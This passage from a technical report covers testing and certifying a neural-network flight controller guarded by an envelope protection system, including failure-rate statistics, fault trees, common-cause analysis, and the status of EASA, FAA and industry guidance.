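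In an earlier campaign, reported in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the network and then repaired it. They described runway scenes in a specialized programming language, searched for failures in X-Plane, sorted them by type and confirmed their causes with targeted tests. Retraining the network with these results eliminated several types of failure and improved the system's overall performance. After such a repair, testers need new cases, because passing the ones used for retraining is weak evidence that the network will handle others.

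A search is not always necessary to find failures. Akinwande and colleagues found most failures in the braking example by uniform random sampling, where more than a third of the cells contained a failure. A protection that is nearly ready for service should fail far less often, which makes random sampling inefficient. But search results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the software selects cases for being dangerous. A campaign therefore needs a search to find defects and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

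The next step is to replay the worst cases on the real flight computer with real sensors, which exposes delays, rounding and missed deadlines that the simulator left out. Testers should also replay some ordinary cases and compare the margins with the simulated ones, because a systematic difference casts doubt on the whole test campaign. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reports experiments that progress similarly, from two simulators to a one-tenth scale car with a real camera in a miniature city. A small car is convenient for finding software and camera problems, but it cannot reproduce how a wing behaves near the stall.

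In flight, testers can corrupt the data between the sensor and the computer under test. The sensor keeps working, so the safety pilot and the recorder still receive correct values. Testers should start with small errors, far from the limits, as in any expansion of a flight envelope. The pilot needs an independent way to disconnect the system, as in earlier crewed trials of run-time assurance. Corrupting data in software does not reproduce the physical cause of a fault, so a few tests, on the ground or in a wind tunnel, should use real water, ice or dirt.

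### How far failure-free testing can go

If a system fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it survives n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). This probability is below 5 percent when λ is larger than 3/n, so after n independent hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
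|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 runs | 299 runs |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 runs |
| At most 1 failure in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The air data units behind the Qantas accident had 128 million hours of service. Even with no failures, that would have supported claiming a failure rate no lower than about 2 per 100 million hours.

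Failures raise the number of tests needed. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the general rule for independent runs drawn from the conditions of actual use. If k of N runs fail, the probability that a new run is safe follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With no failures, this rule gives the table above. With one failure, supporting a claim that at most 1 in 100 runs fail takes about 470 runs instead of 299. If testers repair the system after a failure, they must not count earlier successes toward the new version.

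Simulation is faster but does not remove the limit. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about four months, but they would measure only the simulated aircraft's failure rate. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the simulator had left out a fault that destroys the aircraft within an hour, that chance alone would be a thousand times larger than the claimed failure rate.

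Testing becomes feasible when engineers divide the claim into two parts and test each separately. The earlier calculation met the target of one failure per billion hours with a controller that reaches the limit once in 100,000 hours and a protection that fails once in 10,000 interventions. Demonstrating each figure with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 hours in which the controller never reaches the limit and about 30,000 interventions in which the protection never fails. Both figures then hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

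That calculation assumed independent failures, so shared sensor faults need a separate one. In the example specification, all vanes freeze together once in ten million hours. To keep accidents from this cause below one in a billion hours, the protection may fail in at most 1 of 100 such freezes. Testers can support that with 299 runs in which the protection never fails, each with a freeze injected at a moment drawn at random from realistic flights. If ten kinds of fault, each this frequent, must together stay below the same accident limit, each kind needs about 3,000 runs. That many runs is manageable, but the claim also depends on the assumed fault frequency, which only service records can support, and on the specification including every important fault.

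## Making the certification case

An airliner may enter service only after its designer has shown a regulator that it meets the safety rules, a process called certification. For onboard systems, this begins with a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and its occupants, and work out how rare that failure must be.

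### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

European and US rules for large aeroplanes use the same scale:

| Class | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
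| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The development assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test software and electronics. Regulators rely on it because they do not assign failure rates to software. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning that only hardware counts as failing at random, and that a rigorous development process has to keep the risk of software errors acceptably low.

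A stall close to the ground can kill everyone on board, so for the invented aircraft an angle of attack above 15 degrees counts as a catastrophic failure. The target probability of exceeding that angle is therefore one in a billion per flight hour.

The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. European guidance treats several failures as one if engineers cannot show that they are independent. If two vanes freeze because one person wet both, that would count as a single failure. A design that then loses both its controller and its protection does not comply.

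Many of the general rules on stalling date from aircraft that a pilot could stall on purpose. For aircraft with envelope protection, regulators therefore add special conditions, which are binding requirements for one aircraft type. The US special conditions for the Airbus A350 and similar aircraft include these:

- The protection has to engage smoothly and leave the pilot able to change the flight path as needed.
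- The aircraft has to remain safe when gusts, fast manoeuvres or manufacturing tolerances carry it past the nominal limit.
- Limits that act at the same time must not work against each other.
- Failures must not tighten a limit so much that the aircraft can no longer manoeuvre safely.
- The crew has to receive an alert when failures change the protection, unless such failures are extremely improbable.

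The Lufthansa A321 with two frozen vanes came close to the situation in the fourth requirement, because its pilots had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. The fifth requirement is written for aircraft with a crew. When a learned controller is flying the aircraft, the alert has to reach software, either as an input that engineers included in the controller's training or as a trigger for a backup.

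### Working through a fault tree

A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the accident requires two independent failures, their probabilities multiply, and if either of two rare events is enough, their probabilities add.

Suppose the learned controller needs rescue once in 1,000 flight hours, and an independent protection fails once in a million demands. The aircraft then leaves its envelope at a rate of

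10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which just meets the target. Now suppose that one sensor fault, occurring once in a million hours, misleads the controller and defeats the protection at the same time. The total becomes

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

about a thousand times the target. Making the protection ten times more reliable against the controller's own errors would reduce this total by less than a tenth of a percent. The only useful remedies are to make the shared fault rarer or to make the protection survive it.

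The example fault specification contains two shared faults at exactly this rate, a bias in vanes that technicians calibrated with the same faulty tool and a drift in vanes of the same make and age. A designer can give each shared fault its own branch and divide the allowed accident rate among them:

| Initial event | Rate per hour | Protection may fail in at most | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
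| Controller error with healthy sensors | 10⁻³ | 4 in 10 million cases | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared bias | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shared drift | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Freeze of all vanes | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Delay on a shared data bus | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dropout of a shared power supply | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

This leaves 10⁻¹⁰ for spikes and arbitrary errors in single sensors. Under the single-failure rule, the protection may fail only if there is also a second, independent failure, such as a gyroscope that had already stopped working. A design that always loses control after one particular kind of freeze breaks the rule, even if the sum stays below the target.

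Different rows need different evidence. About 30,000 simulation runs without a failure can support the figure for bias, with another 30,000 for drift and 3,000 for freezes. This gives 95 percent confidence in each figure and at least 85 percent confidence that all three hold. If each message carries a time stamp, engineers can prove that the software detects delays and dropouts. The first row would take 7.5 million interventions without a failure, so it has to rely on the proof of the switching logic, level A development and the measured reliability of the hardware.

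A protection can also fail long before anyone needs it. Suppose its computer fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a self-test checks it before each ten-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, the probability that it has already failed is 5 × 10⁻⁵, 125 times the limit in the first row. With two independent computers, either of which can provide the protection, the average falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A reviewer should ask how a failure in each part of the protection would be detected and how long it could stay hidden.

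### Evidence that failures are independent

ARP4761, the industry guideline for aircraft safety assessments, divides the search for common causes of failure into three analyses. One covers equipment installed close together, one covers outside events such as bird strikes, and one covers shared designs, manufacturing and maintenance. A learned controller adds to the possible common causes because parts that share no hardware can still share training data.

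| Possible link | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Location | An inspection of the real aircraft for places where one leak, fire or broken part could reach both systems |
| Weather and outside events | The effect of ice, hail, birds, lightning and radiation on each sensor in both systems |
| Maintenance | Work instructions that stop one person or tool from affecting every vane on the same day |
| Power and data | Tests that remove each power supply and data bus in turn |
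| Shared software | A list of all filters, libraries and unit conversions that both systems use |
| Aerodynamic data | Proof that engineers checked the protection against flight data that nobody used to train the controller |
| Flight conditions | Records of interventions and faults, sorted by weather, speed and angle of attack |

The aerodynamic data need particular attention because an error in them can affect both the controller and its protection. If the data overstate the elevator's power near the stall, a controller trained on them flies too close to the limit, and a protection designed with them starts its recovery too late. A fault tree that lists only equipment failures would omit this shared cause and show the controller and the protection as independent.

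Even systems with nothing in common can fail together if the same conditions strain both. Suppose icing occurs in 1 percent of flight hours but accounts for half of the controller's demands on the protection and half of the protection's average probability of failure. If the averages are 0.001 demands per hour and a 10⁻⁶ probability of failure, then in icing the demand rate is 0.05 per hour and the probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The accident rate over all hours is about 0.01 × 0.05 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 25 times the product of the two averages. Engineers should therefore measure the protection's reliability in the conditions where the controller tends to need it.

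For designs that duplicate a function for reliability, EASA suggests checking that the independent parts have uncorrelated errors. This check is sensible, but even a small correlation matters. If two parts each fail in one of 1,000 cases, both fail in one of a million if they are independent, but in 11 of a million if their failures have a correlation of just 0.01. A test with 10,000 cases would probably see no joint failure either way. Statistical tests can therefore reveal a strong correlation, but the argument that joint failures are very rare has to come from the physical analyses.

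### What EASA asks of learned components

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets objectives for the company seeking approval (the applicant) and describes ways of meeting them that EASA expects to accept. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under their supervision (Level 2). A learned controller that a pilot monitors and can override would fall under Level 2. Without a pilot who can step in at any time, it would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.

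Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment that accounts for the use of machine learning. EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B. This would rule out a learned flight controller that could by itself cause a loss of control, which is catastrophic. However, ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows one of two independent parts to have level C if the other has level A and both must go wrong to cause a catastrophe. A learned controller could therefore have level C if the independent protection around it has level A.

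EASA is less certain to accept this for a flight controller. Issue 02 lets applicants assign levels down to the learned component but forbids lowering the level of individual items inside it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer read this strictly, to mean that a component cannot be given a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. Their caution deserves weight because all three work for aircraft and avionics companies. An applicant should settle the question with the regulator before designing the protection, because everything else depends on the answer.

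EASA also expects applicants to plan for inputs outside the operational design domain, the declared conditions for which engineers developed the component. It names sensor failure as one cause of such inputs. The applicant should detect them, keep the component working where possible and keep the whole system safe. EASA considers that checking the boundaries could be relatively simple for systems with only a few inputs. A range check is simple, but it would miss a vane frozen at 4 degrees because that reading is within the normal range.

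Objective DA-03 provides a better way to define the domain because it lets the permitted range of one input depend on another. For the invented aircraft, the designer could require the vane reading to stay within 1.5 degrees of the angle calculated from lift. A frozen vane would then leave the domain soon after the wing's angle changed, and the monitor would have to react. Without this relation, a controller with frozen vanes could formally remain inside its domain until it stalled the aircraft.

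Several other objectives bear on degraded inputs:

| Objective | Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| DA-05, DM-04 | Describe how software prepares data, including how it fills gaps | Whether a substitute for a missing angle looks like a healthy reading |
| DM-07 | Verify that the data are complete and represent the whole domain | How many real measurements lie near the limit, and which simulator produced the rest |
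| LM-02 | Confirm that the component does not learn in operation | Whether any part of the controller adapts during flight |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Verify stable output when inputs fluctuate, for example from sensor noise | How far the command changes for each degree of vane error |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Test adverse conditions and inputs outside the domain | Whether the tests include every fault in the specification |
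| LM-16, IMP-12 | Cover all pairs of domain parameters in the performance evaluation | Whether dangerous combinations of three or more also occur |
| IMP-11 | Test on the real computer with representative connections to the sensors | Real delays, rounding and substituted values |

LM-12 concerns the trained model and IMP-09 the version that runs on the aircraft. For the example controller from the closed-loop proof, each degree of vane error changes the command by 4 degrees per second squared. In a larger network, the same error can change the command much more in some parts of the domain than in others, so an average is not enough.

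Under DM-07, EASA prefers real data for testing but accepts synthetic data as a supplement, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. This avoids the need to collect data from thousands of real stalls, but the most important test cases may then come from the region where the simulator is least accurate.

Covering all pairs of parameter values, as LM-16 and IMP-12 call for, can leave most three-way combinations untested. Suppose six parameters describe a flight, including the sensors' condition, the angle of attack and its rate, and each has ten possible values. Between 100 and 200 well-chosen runs can cover every pair of values. But any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, so at least 800 of them would remain untested. Frozen vanes at an angle of attack above 12 degrees during a fast rotation are one such three-way combination, and a reviewer should ask for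 it specifically.

#### Monitoring in service

Two further objectives apply after the aircraft enters service. SA-02 requires applicants to decide which data to record, and SA-03 requires them to set thresholds that show when a design assumption no longer holds. For example, if the controller needs rescue once in 1,000 hours, as the fault tree assumes, a fleet should see about ten interventions in 10,000 hours. The probability of 16 or more is just under 5 percent, so 16 would be a reasonable threshold for an investigation.

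If the protection intervenes less often, the controller may have improved, or a frozen vane may be stopping the protection from acting. Recording the residuals between the vanes and the other sensors helps to tell these apart.

### Binding rules, published guidance and drafts

Learned components must meet the same system safety rules as everything else on the aircraft, but the additional guidance for them is mostly provisional. EASA states that Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, is not definitive guidance. It can still become binding on a particular project, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, according to its AI Roadmap 2.0.

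According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, is dated 3 June 2026, and comments were due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. Both additions matter here because many learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning and a pilotless aircraft needs Level 3.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes two ideas from them that could affect envelope protection. At Level 3, an independent system could take the role of a human supervisor. A component that makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The first idea fits run-time assurance well, but the second would probably not help a flight controller. Since this account is second-hand and the proposal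 may change, an applicant should rely only on the final text.

EASA is developing the formal rules separately. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The notice is not binding until EASA completes this process.

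#### The industry standard

The joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), committee slides from August of that year, gave June 2026 as the publication target. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Anyone planning to use the standard should check whether it was published by then.

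Its first issue will cover only components trained on labelled examples before flight, and only up to level C. This excludes controllers that learn in flight and those trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. EUROCAE lists a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

An engineer could try to avoid the restriction by training a second network on labelled examples of the first one's outputs. The training method would then fit the standard, but the labels would come from an unverified controller. The applicant would still have to show that the labels are correct, so this would save little work.

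The slides also describe sensors as hardware that fails at random. This is the usual treatment in aviation, but it suits a broken wire better than a miscalibrated or wet vane, because the same cause can affect several vanes. The common-cause analysis therefore has to cover these shared failures, which a random failure rate leaves out.

#### The FAA's approach

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA develops general guidance first, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns from individual projects and agrees on the required evidence case by case in documents called issue papers. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Under the roadmap, early approvals would cover low-risk functions and networks that stay fixed after training.

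Their main example is a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance. The function is assigned design assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The example is a useful precedent for the documents an applicant needs, but it gives little indication of what the FAA would accept for a controller that moves the elevator.

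The FAA worries that the industry standard concentrates on the development process and doesn't cover the finished component enough. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. It also defines unintended behaviour as the output for inputs outside the design domain. If that domain covers only working vanes, anything the controller does when a vane is frozen is unintended behaviour, and a reviewer can therefore ask for evidence about it.

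| Document | Status at the latest report in 2026 | Binding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety rules for large aeroplanes | In force | Yes | All onboard systems |
| Special conditions | In force for individual projects | Yes, for that project | What the regulator writes into them |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No | Levels 1 and 2, below assurance levels A and B at first |
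| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August | No | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules, EASA's responses awaited in September | No | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in late October, due by 31 December | No | Training on labelled examples, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | No | Principles for early projects |

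No published aviation standard on this list yet covers how to certify a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. The draft standard excludes reinforcement learning, and EASA's guidance on it is still a proposal. An applicant can start a project under special conditions, but will have to agree with the regulator on much of the evidence during the project.

### Objectives that are hard to check

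Engineers can agree with an objective and still have no way to show that they have met it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes a similar criticism, calling how to achieve EASA's objectives an open question because the agency does not specify tools or processes. The paper offers its own set of tools and processes.

The most difficult case is probably LM-04, which asks for a bound on how much worse a network may perform in operation than in development. Statistical learning theory provides such bounds. Issue 02 gives one in which the gap is below

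√[(d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

with probability 1 − δ. Here N is the number of training examples, and d, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many different patterns the type of network can fit. For a small network, take d = 10,000. With a million examples and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a gap of 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take over a billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too large to be useful for neural networks.

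A separate test set gives a much better result. About 15,000 independent test cases bound the error rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence, whatever the network's size. But this bound rests on statistical evidence from tests, so a controller could meet it and still fail every time at high angles of attack.

Other objectives rely on judgement. EASA expects experts to assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods. In a footnote, it says that linking machine learning probabilities to those in safety assessments is challenging. A network that misreads 1 percent of inputs does not necessarily fail once in 100 hours, because a single wrong command may have no effect, while a persistent error may cause a stall.

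EASA has partly answered the criticism in advance. It says it excludes levels A and B partly because there are no accepted methods for meeting the most demanding objectives, and that it will revisit the limit as experience grows. It also expects to refine its guidance with results from MLEAP, an EU research project on methods for checking data and robustness. This is a reasonable response for a pilot's assistant, but it does not help an applicant who needs level A for the learned component itself.

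Not prescribing specific tools also has an advantage, since methods change quickly. Issue 02 calls formal methods for robustness promising but limited to small regions around individual inputs. The competition results for ACAS Xu show that verifiers can now cover much larger regions in minutes for controllers with only a few inputs. A rule that had named the tools of 2024 might have kept applicants from taking advantage of this progress.

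Protection around the controller further simplifies certification, because the case then depends on how often the protection has to intervene, and engineers can measure a rate of one intervention per 1,000 hours in flight. The objectives that are hardest to check matter most when the learned component has no independent protection, or when the protection itself relies on a learned component.

### Rules for cars and industrial plant

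Car makers treat faults and performance limitations separately. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that freezes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a healthy camera. It aims to make the remaining risk acceptably small by reducing both known and undiscovered dangerous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards to address AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, safety requirements and the argument that the system is safe.

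It is useful to distinguish faults in aircraft sensors from errors in sensors that are working properly. A vane blocked by ice has a fault, but a flow-direction probe that lags in a fast pitch-up may be in perfect condition, and its error can be just as dangerous. A fault specification that lists only broken sensors would omit the lag error, so the designer has to include it in the envelope protection margin.

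IEC 61508 sets safety integrity levels for protective systems in process plants. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the highest level requires an average probability of failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand. The fault tree at the start of this section uses an assumed probability of 10⁻⁶, ten times better than the best end of that range. The aircraft's protection has to act more often, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows that one failure in a million demands is an ambitious claim.

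The standard also includes a simple method for counting common-cause failures. Engineers assume that a fraction β of all failures in one channel will affect the redundant channels too, and they estimate β from a checklist on separation, diversity and maintenance. Typical values for sensors are between 1 and 10 percent. If each vane has an undetected failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and β is 5 percent, all vanes fail together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The estimate is rough, but it is much safer than assuming that β is zero. Many plants can also shut down when their protection loses its sensors, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

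### A model argument for the invented aircraft

An assurance case is a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence and stated assumptions. It helps a reviewer most when it also lists the observations that would prove each assumption wrong. Engineers can then look for those observations during tests and in service.

The main claim for the invented aircraft is that its angle of attack exceeds 15 degrees less than once per billion flight hours while a learned controller is in command. The design always limits the controller's nose-up command to 4 degrees per second squared. The monitor uses the margins for healthy sensors until the vane readings no longer fit the other data, then switches to a backup that doesn't use the vanes. The numbers come from the earlier calculations and the example fault specification, and a real project would have to replace the invented ones with its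 own measurements.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wing does not stall below 15 degrees | Wind-tunnel and flight tests | The wing is clean and undamaged | Reference instruments show a stall at a lower angle, for example with ice |
| The backup stops the nose in time | Checked proof and flight recoveries in small steps | Nose-down acceleration reaches 20 degrees per second squared, and switching takes at most 0.1 seconds | The predicted peak, α + q²/40, rises during a full nose-down recovery, or the log shows a longer delay |
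| Healthy sensors stay within 1 degree and 1 degree per second | Comparison with reference instruments in fast manoeuvres near the limit | Vanes in service behave like those in the tests | A vane without a fault differs from the reference by more than 1 degree |
| The monitor detects larger vane errors in time | Fault-injection runs that begin manoeuvres after the fault | The angle calculated from the other sensors is accurate near the limit | Recorded flights show an error in that angle large enough to hide a dangerous vane fault |
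| The backup can fly without the vanes | Simulation and flight tests with the vanes disconnected | Pitch attitude and engine power data survive every shared vane fault | One power or data failure removes the vanes and the attitude data together |
| The controller needs rescue at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 representative flight hours without an intervention | Operation resembles the tests, and the network stays unchanged | The fleet records 16 or more interventions in 10,000 hours, or engineers retrain the network |
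| The protection meets its reliability target in each branch of the fault tree | Proof, level A development, self-tests, hardware records and fault injection | The fault specification lists every shared cause, with rates that are not too low | One event affects the controller and the protection in a way that the specification does not list |

The assumptions in the first, third and fourth rows need special attention in service because ordinary aircraft carry no reference instruments and never record the true angle of attack. The operator could fit reference instruments to a few aircraft, or regularly compare vane readings with angles calculated from lift and from motion over the ground. If an assumption fails, the engineers have to recalculate every claim that uses it. Until then, the operator can restrict the aircraft to slower manoeuvres and wider margins, or take the learned controller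 out of command.
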